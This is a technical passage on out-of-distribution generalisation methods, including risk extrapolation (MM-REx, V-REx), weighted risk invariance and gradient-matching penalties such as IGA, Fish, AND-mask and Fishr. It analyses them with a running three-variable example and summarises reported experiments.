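MM-REx, or minimax risk extrapolation, extends the practice of training on the worst environment. Minimising the largest training risk protects against any mixture of the training environments, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of their risks. MM-REx also allows negative weights. For m environments with risks R₁, …, Rₘ, it minimises

max Σₑ αₑRₑ, over all weights αₑ that sum to 1 and are each at least α_min.

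The maximum gives every environment except the worst the smallest allowed weight, and the worst one gets the rest. The objective therefore equals

(1 − m·α_min)·maxₑ Rₑ + α_min·Σₑ Rₑ.

Suppose two environments have risks of 1 and 4, and the minimum weight is −1. The environment with the higher risk gets weight 2 and the other gets −1, so the objective is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. With a minimum weight of 0, the objective would be 4, the worst-case risk. The negative weight extrapolates beyond the higher risk by 3, the gap between the two risks.

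In Colored MNIST, weights of 8 and −7 on the two training environments reproduce the test environment exactly, because colour then agrees with the label in 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of images. A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in training, so its extrapolated error rate is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. A classifier that reads the digits perfectly has an error rate of 25% in all three environments. Its worst-case error is lower than the colour classifier's whenever the minimum weight is below −0.5. In other problems, the weighted combination can assign a negative probability to some examples, in which case it doesn't describe a possible environment.

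V-REx, the second objective, penalises the variance of the risks:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + λ·Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

For risks of 1 and 4, the variance is 2.25. With two environments, MM-REx amounts to penalising the absolute difference between the risks, and V-REx penalises its square. Both force the risks to be equal as α_min goes to minus infinity (MM-REx) or λ goes to infinity (V-REx). Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, perhaps because its gradient changes smoothly where the two risks cross. Later work has mostly adopted V-REx. *RMBRec* (2026) found it the best of the invariance penalties it compared in a recommender system, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses it as a baseline in a search for directions that represent concepts inside language models.

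### Raising the loss in the easiest environment

Both objectives can reward a model for doing worse. In V-REx, the derivative of the objective with respect to one environment's risk is

1 + (2λ/m)(Rₑ − R̄),

where R̄ is the average risk. For risks of 1 and 4, this is 1 − 1.5λ in the easier environment. Once λ exceeds 2/3, the derivative is negative, and gradient descent tries to increase the loss there. In MM-REx, the same thing happens whenever the minimum weight is negative.

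This is sometimes necessary. Under the feature-noise shift of the running example, the ERM predictor has risks of 0.59 and 0.84, while the predictor X1 has a risk of 1 in both environments. A model that stops using X2 does worse in both environments, and its risk rises most where X2 was most reliable.

Krueger and colleagues also give an example with no spurious feature, in which a model is too limited to distinguish two types of input, A and B. It predicts A with probability p for every input. Misclassifying a B gives a loss of 4, and misclassifying an A gives a loss of 2. If a share q of the inputs is B, the risk is 2(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq. Suppose q is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. ERM then gives p = 1, with risks of 0.4 and 0.8, but its risk would be 3.6 if q rose to 0.9. Minimising the worst training risk also gives p = 1. The two training risks are equal only at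 p = 1/3, where the risk is 4/3 for every q. That is the lowest worst-case risk over all q that any p can guarantee, but it is more than triple ERM's risk in the easier training environment.

Equal risks alone don't make a predictor good. As with IRMv1, the penalty can be zero for a predictor that always outputs zero, because under the feature-noise shift its risk is 2 in both environments. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between an environment with high loss because the model fits it poorly and one with high loss because its labels are noisy. When the labels are noisy, the model can equalise the risks only by making worse predictions in other environments.

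### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to recover the causes of Y. They consider the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal, and they make four assumptions:

1. The inputs include all the direct causes of Y.
2. The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. The mechanism that produces Y from its causes never changes.
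3. The noise is equally large everywhere, so the best predictor based on the causes has the same expected loss at every input.
4. For each input variable, three of the environments fix that variable at three different values. The variables follow a linear model with Gaussian noise, and the loss is squared error.

The first assumption makes the causal predictor available to the model. The second and third ensure that the causal predictor has equal risk across environments. The fourth rules out every other predictor, by the following argument.

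Write Y as Σ γᵢXᵢ + ε and the predictor as Σ βᵢXᵢ. The error is then Σ δᵢXᵢ + ε, where δᵢ = γᵢ − βᵢ. Suppose some of the δᵢ are not zero. Among the corresponding variables, choose the one that comes last in the causal order, Xⱼ, so that changing it leaves the others alone. If an intervention fixes Xⱼ at x, the error is δⱼx + U, where U collects the remaining terms and does not depend on x. The risk is

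δⱼ²x² + 2δⱼE[U]·x + E[U²].

This is a quadratic in x, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different values of x therefore cannot all give the same risk. This contradicts the requirement of equal risks, so every δᵢ must be zero.

The running example shows why two interventions may not be enough. If we fix X2 at x, the risk of aX1 + bX2 is (1 − a)²v + n + b²x². Setting X2 to 1 and to −1 gives equal risks for every b. A third environment with X2 set to 2 forces b to be zero. Three different settings of X1 then force a to be 1.

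Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of the errors, while this theorem uses only their mean square. However, with d input variables, the theorem requires 3d interventions, each setting a known variable to a chosen value. When the inputs are pixels, nobody can intervene on the background of a photograph in this way.

A second theorem drops the linearity assumption and allows any predictor, but it requires equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. If a predictor departs from the true mechanism at some input, the error will show up in an environment that always produces that input. The theorem needs infinitely many environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the principle.

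*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) weakens the fourth assumption. Its theorem requires Y to be linear in the inputs but allows any form for the relationships among the inputs. Instead of specific interventions, it requires that no other linear predictor have a risk equal to the causal predictor's in every environment, or lower by the same amount in every environment. The theorem still assumes that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, and the paper notes that any method based on equal risks must assume this.

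### Equal risks on the running example

For f = aX1 + bX2, the error is (a + b − 1)X1 + (b − 1)Z1 + bZ2. The three terms are independent, so the risk is

(a + b − 1)²v + (b − 1)²n + b²s.

Each shift raises one of v, n and s from 1 to 4. The risks are equal only if the coefficient of that quantity is zero.

| Shift | Difference between the risks | Equal risks require | Best predictor with equal risks | Its risk |
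|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise | 3b² | b = 0 | X1 | 1 |
| Label-noise | 3(b − 1)² | b = 1 | X2 | 1 |
| Input | 3(a + b − 1)² | a + b = 1 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 1/2 |

Under the feature-noise shift, the best weight b on X2 approaches the correct value of zero as λ grows, but slowly, because the penalty is proportional to b⁴, which is very flat near zero. The weight falls from 0.286 with no penalty to 0.133 at λ = 100 and 0.034 at λ = 10,000. In a new environment with s = 100, these weights give risks of 8.7, 2.5 and 1.05.

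#### The label-noise shift

Under the label-noise shift, requiring equal risks selects the wrong variable, X2. The error of X1 is the label noise, whose variance rises from 1 to 4, while the error of X2 is Z2, whose variance stays at 1, so only X2 has equal risks. X2 also has the lower average loss, so no penalty weight can make X1 the better choice. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the solution moves from the ERM predictor, which gives X2 a weight of 5/7, towards X2 alone. The penalty therefore does worse than ordinary training in a new environment with n = 1 and s = 100, where X1 has a risk of 1, the ERM predictor has a risk of 51, and X2 has a risk of 100.

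Krueger and colleagues derived this failure themselves from the same three-variable model. It is hard to avoid with a penalty that depends only on the risks. When a + b = 1, the risk is (b − 1)²n + b²s, and exchanging n with s has the same effect as exchanging the weights on X1 and X2. A shift in label noise therefore produces the same risks as the corresponding shift in feature noise with the weights exchanged, so the risks alone don't show which variable is the cause.

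Wang and colleagues describe the same dependence more generally by expanding the penalty around zero weight on the spurious feature. If the risks without that feature are equal, V-REx gradually shrinks the feature's weight but does not remove it at any finite penalty strength. If those risks vary together with the feature's link to the label, the penalty gains a lower-order term, which can change whether the model uses the feature at all. Label noise produces such a term in the running example, where the variance of the risks is 9(1 − b)⁴/4 and so falls as b, the weight on X2, rises from 0.

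A natural correction is to subtract the variance of Y in each environment from the risk in that environment. Krueger and colleagues tried this, but it did not work in their experiments. The running example suggests why. The risk of X1 is n and the variance of Y is v + n, so the corrected risk is −v. This is constant under the label-noise shift, as intended, but it changes under the input shift, where the uncorrected risk was constant.

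Whether this failure matters depends on how often label noise differs between real environments. Krueger and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that there are no interventions on Y, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to tolerate changes in label noise. Two hospitals whose doctors differ in how reliably they make a diagnosis would violate this assumption, and one could not detect the violation from the risks alone.

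#### The input shift

Under the input shift, every predictor with a + b = 1 has the same risk in all environments, including X2 alone. The penalty is therefore weaker here than IRMv1's, which X2 alone does not satisfy. Minimising the average loss among these predictors gives (X1 + X2)/2, as ERM and IRMv1 also do.

Whether this predictor counts as invariant depends on the definition. Given X1 and X2, the label has mean (X1 + X2)/2 and variance 1/2 in both environments. The predictor is therefore invariant in IRM's sense, and even in the stricter sense that the whole distribution of the label given the inputs stays the same. Krueger and colleagues count any predictor as invariant under pure covariate shift, because the complete input already has a fixed relationship to the label.

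The predictor is not invariant in the causal sense, because X2 is an effect of Y and its relationship to Y could change. If only v changes in future environments, (X1 + X2)/2 is the best possible predictor, with a risk of 1/2 for every v. If s rises to 100, its risk is 25.25. As with IRMv1, this limitation comes from the environments rather than the penalty.

The theorem in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* correctly gives no guarantee in this case. In both environments, the risk of a mixture with a + b = 1 equals the risk of X1 plus 2b² − 2b, so it is no higher than that of X1 for any b between 0 and 1. The causal predictor is therefore not the only one that meets the condition. The paper also tested the favourable case. It drew 1,000 environments from this three-variable model, varying only the noise in X2, and trained a predictor to minimise a high quantile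 of the risks across environments. As the quantile approached 1, the coefficients approached 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

### Spurious features with equal risks

When there are several spurious features, a model can combine them so that its risk is the same in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove two results of this kind, using the Gaussian model from their analysis of IRM.

In the first case, the noise in the spurious features has the same variance in every environment, and there are at least as many spurious features as environments. The earlier example of two spurious features whose changes cancel fits this case, because their sum has the same relationship to the label in both environments. A predictor that uses this sum along with the invariant features therefore has equal risk in both environments and a lower loss than the invariant predictor. Its V-REx objective is then lower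 at every penalty weight.

The second result allows the noise to vary. Suppose a combination of spurious features has mean Y and standard deviation 1 in one environment, and mean 2Y and standard deviation 2 in another. Predicting the label from its sign gives an error rate of about 16% in both. IRM would reject this combination because the best logistic head has a slope of 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, but a penalty on the variance of the error rates would be zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor built this way from them alone beats the invariant predictor at every penalty weight. This result is for the error rate, which one cannot train on directly.

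Their nonlinear counterexample also applies here. The misleading predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a fraction p of the training inputs. Its error rates therefore differ between environments by at most p, so their variance is at most p²/4. For the value of p computed earlier, the variance is below 4 × 10⁻¹².

### Weighting the examples by the invariant features

The theorem's third assumption can fail even if the relationship between the causes and the label never changes. The label may be harder to predict for some inputs than for others, and one environment may contain more of the hard inputs. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) shows that V-REx fails under this combination of uneven noise and covariate shift, and proposes a correction.

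In one of their examples, the label is 1 if the invariant feature plus standard Gaussian noise is positive. Inputs near zero are hard to classify because a little noise can flip the label. The feature has standard deviation 2 in one training environment and 1/2 in the other. The best classifier based on the invariant feature uses its sign, and has error rates of about 15% in the first environment and 35% in the second. V-REx penalises this classifier for the difference, even though it uses no spurious features. In their simulation, V-REx did not learn the invariant classifier.

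The correction is to compare the losses on the same mix of inputs. Let pᵢ(x) be the density of the invariant features in environment i, and let L(x) be the expected loss at x of a predictor that uses only those features. L is the same function in every environment, because the distribution of the label given the invariant features is fixed. The ordinary risk in environment i is the integral of pᵢ(x)L(x), which changes with pᵢ. Now weight each example from environment i by its density in environment j:

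Rⁱʲ = Eᵢ[pⱼ(x)·loss] = ∫ pᵢ(x)pⱼ(x)L(x) dx.

Exchanging i and j leaves the integral unchanged, so Rⁱʲ = Rʲⁱ. If the predictor also used a spurious feature, its expected loss at x would generally depend on the environment, and the two weighted risks would differ. The objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + λ·Σ (Rⁱʲ − Rʲⁱ)², with the second sum over all pairs of different environments.

Suppose there are two kinds of input, easy and hard, on which the invariant predictor has losses of 1 and 4. Easy inputs make up 80% of the first environment and 20% of the second. The ordinary risks are 1.6 and 3.4, so V-REx imposes a penalty. If each kind is also weighted by its share of the other environment, the risk is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the second.

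The usual remedy for covariate shift is to weight the examples from one environment by the ratio of the two densities. Wong and colleagues avoid this because the ratio can be very large for inputs that are rare in one environment, which makes the estimates noisy. They multiply by a density instead, which gives inputs that occur in only one environment zero weight in the penalty.

Wong and colleagues prove that the weights on all spurious features must be zero in a linear regression model if the weighted risks are equal across environments. The theorem requires more environments than spurious features, and the environments must differ enough to rule out degenerate cases. It also assumes constant label noise. If the noise is uneven, the derivation above still guarantees that the invariant predictor has zero penalty, but the theorem does not establish that every other predictor has a nonzero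 penalty.

#### Learning the densities

The weights depend on the invariant features that the method is meant to find, so Wong and colleagues alternate between training the predictor and training a model of the density of its learned features in each environment. They add a term that rewards high density on the training examples. Without this term, the network could avoid the penalty by separating the environments so completely that every weight was zero.

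The paper gives no guarantee that this procedure converges to the invariant features. In a two-feature Gaussian problem, the procedure started from the exact joint density of the features, and the weight on the spurious feature still went to zero, even when the model initially used only that feature.

#### Experiments with uneven noise

For their main experiment, Wong and colleagues modified Colored MNIST so that the probability of a flipped label depended on the digit. A second version also gave each environment a different mix of digits. They first computed the penalties on simplified data, which replaced each image with its digit and colour. In the version with different mixes, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a predictor that used only the digit and 0.0004 for one that used only the colour, so the wrong predictor had the lower penalty. The weighted penalty was zero for the digit predictor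 and 0.0008 for the colour predictor.

The accuracies on the images, in percent, follow the same pattern.

| Method | Uneven noise, same mix of digits | Uneven noise, different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRMv1 | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

V-REx lost about 9 percentage points when the mix of digits changed, while weighted risk invariance lost less than 1. Weighted risk invariance also did better when the mix was the same, where the V-REx penalty is already lower for a model that uses the digit, so the correction for covariate shift can't explain its whole advantage. Wong and colleagues chose hyperparameters for all the methods using held-out data from the test environment, which a user would not normally have.

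The gains were much smaller on five image datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection for testing generalisation to new environments. With features from a network already trained by ERM, weighted risk invariance averaged 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRMv1.

The weighting does not help with the label-noise shift. In that version of the running example, X1 has the same distribution in both environments, so the weights are the same too. The difference between the weighted risks is a constant times 3(b − 1)², which is zero only when b = 1. The method assumes that the distribution of the label given its causes is fixed. When the label noise changes, the method selects X2, as V-REx does.

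## Equal average gradients across environments

Each environment has a single risk value, but the gradient of that risk has one component for every weight in the model, showing how the risk would change if that weight changed. Several methods compare these gradients across environments. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) groups them as gradient matching, along with MLDG, an older meta-learning method that has nearly the same effect as Fish, one of the methods in the group.

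### Zero gradients and equal gradients

IRM also relies on a gradient, but it requires the gradient to be zero. For f = aX1 + bX2 in the running example, the gradient of the risk has two components:

- for a: 2(a + b − 1)v
- for b: 2[(a + b − 1)v + (b − 1)n + bs]

The head gradient in IRMv1 is a times the first component of the full gradient plus b times the second. At X1, where a = 1 and b = 0, the components are 0 and −2n. The second is negative because adding a little X2 would lower the loss. IRMv1 multiplies this component by zero, so it doesn't affect the head gradient, whereas a method that compares the full gradient includes it.

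If the full gradient is zero in every environment, the same weights are optimal in all of them. In the running example this happens only under the input shift, at (X1 + X2)/2. Equal gradients are a weaker requirement. The difference between two gradients is the gradient of the difference between the risks, so when the gradients are equal, a small change in any weight leaves the gap between the risks unchanged, whatever its size.

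The distinction also matters in theory. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) use differences between the derivatives of the training risks to bound how much worse a classifier can do in a new environment. If one classifier is optimal in every training environment, its gradient is zero in each one, and the leading term in the bound is the difference in curvature. They give a separate result for the case with no such classifier, which they consider the usual one in practice. Both results assume that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments, which rules out a reversed correlation like the one in Colored MNIST.

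### Inter-environment gradient alignment

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises the variance of the environments' mean gradients. Let gₑ be the gradient of the risk in environment e, and ḡ the average of these gradients over the m environments. In the simple form given by *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), IGA is:

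minimise Σₑ Rₑ + λ·(1/m)·Σₑ ‖gₑ − ḡ‖².

With two environments, the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance between the gradients.

The justification starts from Koyama and Yamaguchi's maximal invariant predictor. They define a feature h(X) as invariant if the whole distribution of Y given h(X) is the same in every environment. The maximal invariant predictor is the invariant feature that carries the most information about Y.

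This choice gives the lowest possible worst-case loss if every environment has a suitable counterpart. In the counterpart, h(X) and Y have the same joint distribution, but the rest of the input gives no information about Y beyond what h(X) gives. For photographs of dogs on grass, the counterpart would be photographs of the same dogs against a blank background. The best predictor based on h(X) has the same loss in both environments, and no other predictor has a lower loss in the counterpart. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case loss at least as high. The theorem also requires every other invariant feature to be a function of the chosen one.

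Turning this into a penalty requires a measure of how far the distribution of Y given h(X) in one environment departs from the shared one. IGA models the environment's own distribution as the network's output after one gradient step of size α on that environment's loss, and the shared distribution as the output after a step along ḡ. To first order, the environment's own step lowers its risk by α‖gₑ‖², and the shared step lowers it by α·gₑ·ḡ. Averaged over environments, the difference is α times the IGA penalty, so the penalty measures how much the environments would gain from separate updates. The one-step model is an assumption, so equal gradients do not prove that a feature is invariant.

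#### The extra gradient step

The original objective computes the penalty at the starting weights but evaluates the average loss after a further step along ḡ. Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate this with an example in which X2 is Y times a number that varies by environment, plus noise. The gradients are equal across environments only when the weights are 2 on X1 and 0 on X2. The gradient there is (2, 0), and the predictor is twice as large as it should be. A step of size 1/2 moves the weights to (1, 0), the correct answer.

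In the running example under the feature-noise shift, the weights (0.638, 0) have equal gradients in both environments, but the same step, with size 0.105, takes them to the ERM predictor, (5/7, 2/7). If training can adjust the step size, as in their linear example, it can therefore reach the ERM solution with zero penalty.

Estimating the penalty is also difficult. A gradient computed from a small batch has sampling noise, which inflates the estimated variance between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, so they had to use full batches, which kept them from applying IGA to larger image datasets.

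### Equal gradients on the running example

The table gives the gradient for b at three predictors. In each case a + b = 1, so the gradient for a is zero. The last column is the inner product of the two environments' gradients, which Fish uses.

| Shift | Predictor | Gradient for b in the two environments | IGA penalty | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise | X1 | −2 and −2 | 0 | 4 |
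| Feature-noise | ERM | −0.86 and 0.86 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Feature-noise | X2 | 2 and 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Label-noise | X1 | −2 and −8 | 9 | 16 |
| Label-noise | ERM | 0.86 and −0.86 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Label-noise | X2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Input | X1 | −2 and −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Input | ERM, (X1 + X2)/2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input | X2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the simple form, IGA leads to the same predictors as V-REx: X1 under the feature-noise shift, X2 under the label-noise shift and (X1 + X2)/2 under the input shift. Under each shift, the risks differ by three times a square, such as 3b², whose gradient is zero exactly where the square is zero. The gradients are therefore equal exactly where the risks are equal, so minimising the average loss over those predictors gives the same result for both methods.

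IGA therefore fails as V-REx does under the label-noise shift, where X1 has both a higher penalty and a higher average loss than X2. The maximal-invariant-predictor argument does not cover this case because the spread of Y around X1 changes, which makes X1 non-invariant by that definition. Koyama and Yamaguchi left two tasks out of a set of standard tests for this reason.

Under the feature-noise shift, IGA shrinks the weight on X2 faster than V-REx does as λ increases. The IGA penalty is 9b², whereas the V-REx penalty is proportional to b⁴. Under IGA, b = 2/(7 + 9λ), which is 0.125 at λ = 1, while V-REx reaches that weight only at a λ of about 100. Wang and colleagues class IGA among the penalties that can remove a spurious feature completely at a finite strength, but their result is for a model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights and weight decay also pulls those weights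 towards zero. In the running example, b stays above zero at every finite λ.

Comparing gradients also helps when label noise does not affect X2. Suppose s rises from 1 to 4 as before, and clerical errors add noise of variance 0.75 to the recorded labels in the first environment only. Every predictor's risk there rises by 0.75, but no gradient changes, so IGA still leads to X1. The risks are now equal when 3b² = 0.75, so a strong V-REx penalty leads to b = 1/2, which relies on X2 more than ERM does. IGA does not tolerate the noise in the label-noise shift, because that noise passes from Y into X2.

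### Fish

Fish rewards gradients that point the same way. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, begin with this objective for two environments:

minimise R̄ − γ·(g₁·g₂),

where R̄ is the average risk and γ sets the size of the reward. With more environments, they average the inner product over all pairs. If the inner product is positive, a small step that lowers the risk in one environment also lowers it in the other.

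The inner product grows with the gradients' lengths as well as their agreement, so the objective can reward weights that are far from any minimum. Under the feature-noise shift, the predictor (1 + t)X1 has a risk of 1 + t² and a gradient of (2t, 2t − 2) in both environments. The inner product is 4t² + 4(t − 1)², so if γ exceeds 1/8, the objective falls without limit as t grows. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they divided the inner product by the gradients' lengths to keep the gradients from exploding. In the table, the normalised inner product is 1 for both X1 and X2 under every shift, so it does not distinguish the cause from the effect.

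#### The first-order approximation

Differentiating the inner product requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in a large network. Fish avoids computing them by taking ordinary gradient steps on one environment after another. Let H₂ be the Hessian of the second risk.

1. Starting from θ, take a step of size α on the first environment, to θ − αg₁.
2. At the new point, the second environment's gradient is approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁. Take a step along it.
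3. The total movement is −α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁, plus terms of order α³.
4. If the order of the environments is random, the last term averages to (α²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is (α²/2) times the gradient of g₁·g₂.

Together, the two steps therefore lower the average risk and raise the inner product. Fish takes them on a copy of the model, then moves the original model's parameters partway towards the copy's. If it moved them all the way, it would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent with each batch drawn from a single environment.

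Comparing the two terms shows that γ is effectively α/4, which is only 0.0025 when the step size α is 0.01. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the approximation prevents direct control of γ. They derived a version that restores that control, but found that changing γ made little difference.

Keeping the environments in separate batches did matter in one test of Fish. The task was to classify shapes, with a different pair of colours marking the two shapes in each environment. With ten environments, Fish reached 100% test accuracy, but it fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the batches mixed the environments at random.

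Shi and colleagues criticise IGA because it reduces to ERM whenever the ERM solution is optimal in every training environment. Fish may have the same problem. At such a solution both environments' gradients are zero, so the gradient of their inner product, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂, is zero too. Under the input shift, (X1 + X2)/2 therefore remains a local minimum of the Fish objective when γ is small.

### AND-mask

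AND-mask changes the update but not the loss. In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern found in only one environment still affects the update. They illustrate the problem with two second-hand chess books, one with arrows marking the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. A student could solve every puzzle by learning both shortcuts, without learning chess.

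Their alternative starts from the geometric mean, which is small if any of its inputs is small. If the loss has a curvature of 0.05 along some direction in one environment and 1 in the other, the arithmetic mean is 0.525 but the geometric mean is only 0.22. Using the geometric mean slows learning in directions where the environments disagree. It is undefined for gradients with opposite signs, however, and common optimisers rescale each component anyway. They therefore kept only the test for agreement. For d environments and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, AND-mask updates weight j only if

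|Σₑ sign(gₑ,ⱼ)| ≥ τd.

The update itself is the ordinary average gradient. A threshold of 0 gives ERM, and a threshold of 1 requires every environment to agree.

Parascandolo and colleagues tested the mask on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, treating every image as its own environment. With random labels, an ordinary network memorised the training set, but raising the mask's threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. With the true labels, the masked network still learned and generalised. They nevertheless think AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

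#### Dead zones

When the signs disagree, a weight receives no update, even if it is far from a good value. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) calls such regions dead zones. With d environments there are 2ᵈ possible sign patterns, and a threshold of 1 allows an update for only two. If the signs were random, the mask would block half of all updates with two environments and 94% with five.

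The running example has a dead zone between the two environments' separate optima. Under the feature-noise shift, the best weight on X2 is 1/2 in the first environment and 1/5 in the second. When a + b = 1, the two environments' gradients have opposite signs for any b between these values. Gradient descent with small steps and a threshold of 1 therefore stops at b = 1/5 if it starts from X1, and at b = 1/2 if it starts from X2. Under the label-noise shift, it stops at b = 1/2 or b = 4/5, again depending on the starting point. None of these solutions removes X2.

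Momentum can carry a weight across a dead zone, because the optimiser continues to apply earlier gradients. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that AND-mask's accuracy on a synthetic task depended heavily on momentum, and the method failed without it. AND-mask was also sensitive to noise, which can flip the sign of a tiny gradient and block the update for every environment. Their SAND-mask replaces the on-off rule with a continuous factor that also depends on how closely the gradients agree in size.

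### What averaging hides

Each of these methods first averages the gradients within an environment. Suppose every example in one environment has a gradient of 1 for some weight, while in another environment half the examples have a gradient of 11 and the other half −9. Both averages are 1, so all three methods treat the environments as identical, although the examples in the second push the weight strongly in opposite directions. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) identifies this loss of information as the main limitation of earlier gradient methods and compares the variances of the gradients instead.

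Agreement between averages can also be misleading. At X1, the gradient for b is negative in both environments under every shift, so adding X2 would reduce the loss in both. Fish and AND-mask treat this as agreement, but it shows only that X2 is useful in both training environments, just as grass is useful for recognising cows in any collection where most cows stand on it.

### Pareto optimal gradient matching

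*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in Fish and Fishr and tries to correct them. Fish updates on each environment in turn, so its update direction fluctuates when the environments differ strongly. On Colored MNIST and a set of photographs and drawings, its gradients were no better aligned than ERM's. Optimising the inner product of the environments' gradients directly would avoid the sequential updates, but it requires second derivatives. Fishr aligned the gradients' directions poorly early in training, and later the angles between them were similar to ERM's.

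Their method looks for an update that helps the environment that would otherwise benefit least:

1. Train a separate copy of the current model on each environment for a short time, and record its movement hₑ.
2. Average these movements to get h̄, the approximate ERM update.
3. Search within a ball around h̄ for the update d with the largest value of minₑ hₑ·d. The radius of the ball is c‖h̄‖, where c is a chosen constant.
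4. Move the original model along d.

The search in step 3 reduces to choosing weights π, one per environment, that minimise h_π·h̄ + c‖h̄‖‖h_π‖, where h_π is the weighted average of the movements. The best update in the ball is then h̄ + c‖h̄‖·h_π/‖h_π‖. The method needs no second derivatives.

For example, suppose the movements are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and c is 1/2. Their average is (0.5, 1), and its inner products with the two movements are 2 and 0.5. The method puts all the weight on the second movement and returns about (0.10, 1.40). The inner products are now about 1.6 and 1.3, so the second environment gains much more than it did under the average, and the first gains a little less.

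This makes progress more even but gives the method no way to reject a spurious feature. If c is below 1, the added vector is shorter than h̄, so the update is zero only when h̄ is zero. In the running example, with short training runs on each environment, the method therefore ends at the ERM predictor, which includes X2. A deep network has many minima, so a different path could still lead to a better one.

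Do and colleagues also note that the method can run out of memory on very large models, and that its single weight per environment can rescale that environment's movement but not rotate it. The method saves less computation than they suggest compared with summing inner products over every pair of environments. Shi and colleagues had already shown that this sum equals ‖Σₑ gₑ‖² − Σₑ ‖gₑ‖², up to a constant factor, so the computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of environments.

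## Equal gradient variance and equal curvature

Fishr compares environments by the variance of their gradients instead of the average. Ramé and colleagues justify this by linking gradient variance to the curvature of the loss, and later methods compare the curvature directly.

### How Fishr works

Fishr takes the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the weights of the head. Within each environment, it computes the variance of every component of this gradient, which gives a vector Vₑ with one entry per weight. If V̄ is the average of these vectors over the m environments, the objective is:

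minimise (1/m)·Σₑ Rₑ + λ·(1/m)·Σₑ ‖Vₑ − V̄‖².

In the earlier example of two environments with the same average gradient, the variances are 0 and 100. The Fishr penalty is therefore 50² = 2,500, while IGA's is 0.

A training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from each environment and compute the average risk, as in ERM.
2. Compute each example's gradient in the head, then the variance of each component within each environment.
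3. Smooth these variances over time. The new value is γ times the old one plus 1 − γ times the current estimate, with γ set to 0.95 by default.
4. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, add λ times the penalty to the loss.
5. Update the whole network by gradient descent.

The penalty also changes the features, because the head's gradients depend on them. The smoothing reduces the noise that comes from estimating a variance on one small batch.

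Ramé and colleagues applied Fishr to every layer of a small network, but doing the same with a large image network took too much memory. They also argue that early layers may need to adapt to environments that look very different, such as photographs and sketches. Applied only to the head, Fishr added 2.7% to ERM's training time on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, it added 6.5%. With a different network, Chen and colleagues found that Fishr doubled memory use on PACS and made each step 87% slower, although they caution that their timings also depended on the state of the hardware.

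Fishr ignores how the gradients of different weights vary together. Including this would require a full covariance matrix, which for the DomainNet head would have about 500 billion entries. On Colored MNIST, where the head is small enough to compute the full matrix, using it gave no improvement.

### The link to equal risks

Ramé and colleagues connect Fishr to V-REx through the head's bias, the constant it adds to its output. Consider a two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy. Let p be the probability it gives to class 1, y the label (0 or 1), and zₖ the features. The gradient is p − y for the bias and (p − y)zₖ for the weight on feature k. The variance of the bias gradient is therefore

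E[(p − y)²] − (E[p − y])².

The first term is the mean squared error. If the average error is zero in every environment, the second term is zero, so equal variances imply equal mean squared errors. This is the V-REx condition with squared error in place of cross-entropy.

For the weight on feature k, the same argument gives E[(p − y)²zₖ²], the squared error weighted by the square of the feature. If the feature is either present (1) or absent (0), only examples that have it contribute. Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. But the weighted error also depends on how common the feature is. Suppose the average squared error on examples with the feature is 0.1 in two environments, but 20% of examples have the feature in one and 40% in the other. The weighted errors are then 0.02 and 0.04, and Fishr penalises the difference even though the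 classifier does equally well on those examples in both environments.

The assumption that average gradients are zero in every environment is a strong one, because training to convergence makes only their average over environments zero. Under the feature-noise shift, for example, the ERM predictor has gradients of −0.86 and 0.86 for the weight on X2. Subtracting the mean made almost no difference to Fishr's accuracy in the experiments, but Ramé and colleagues got their best results by matching the gradient means as well as the variances.

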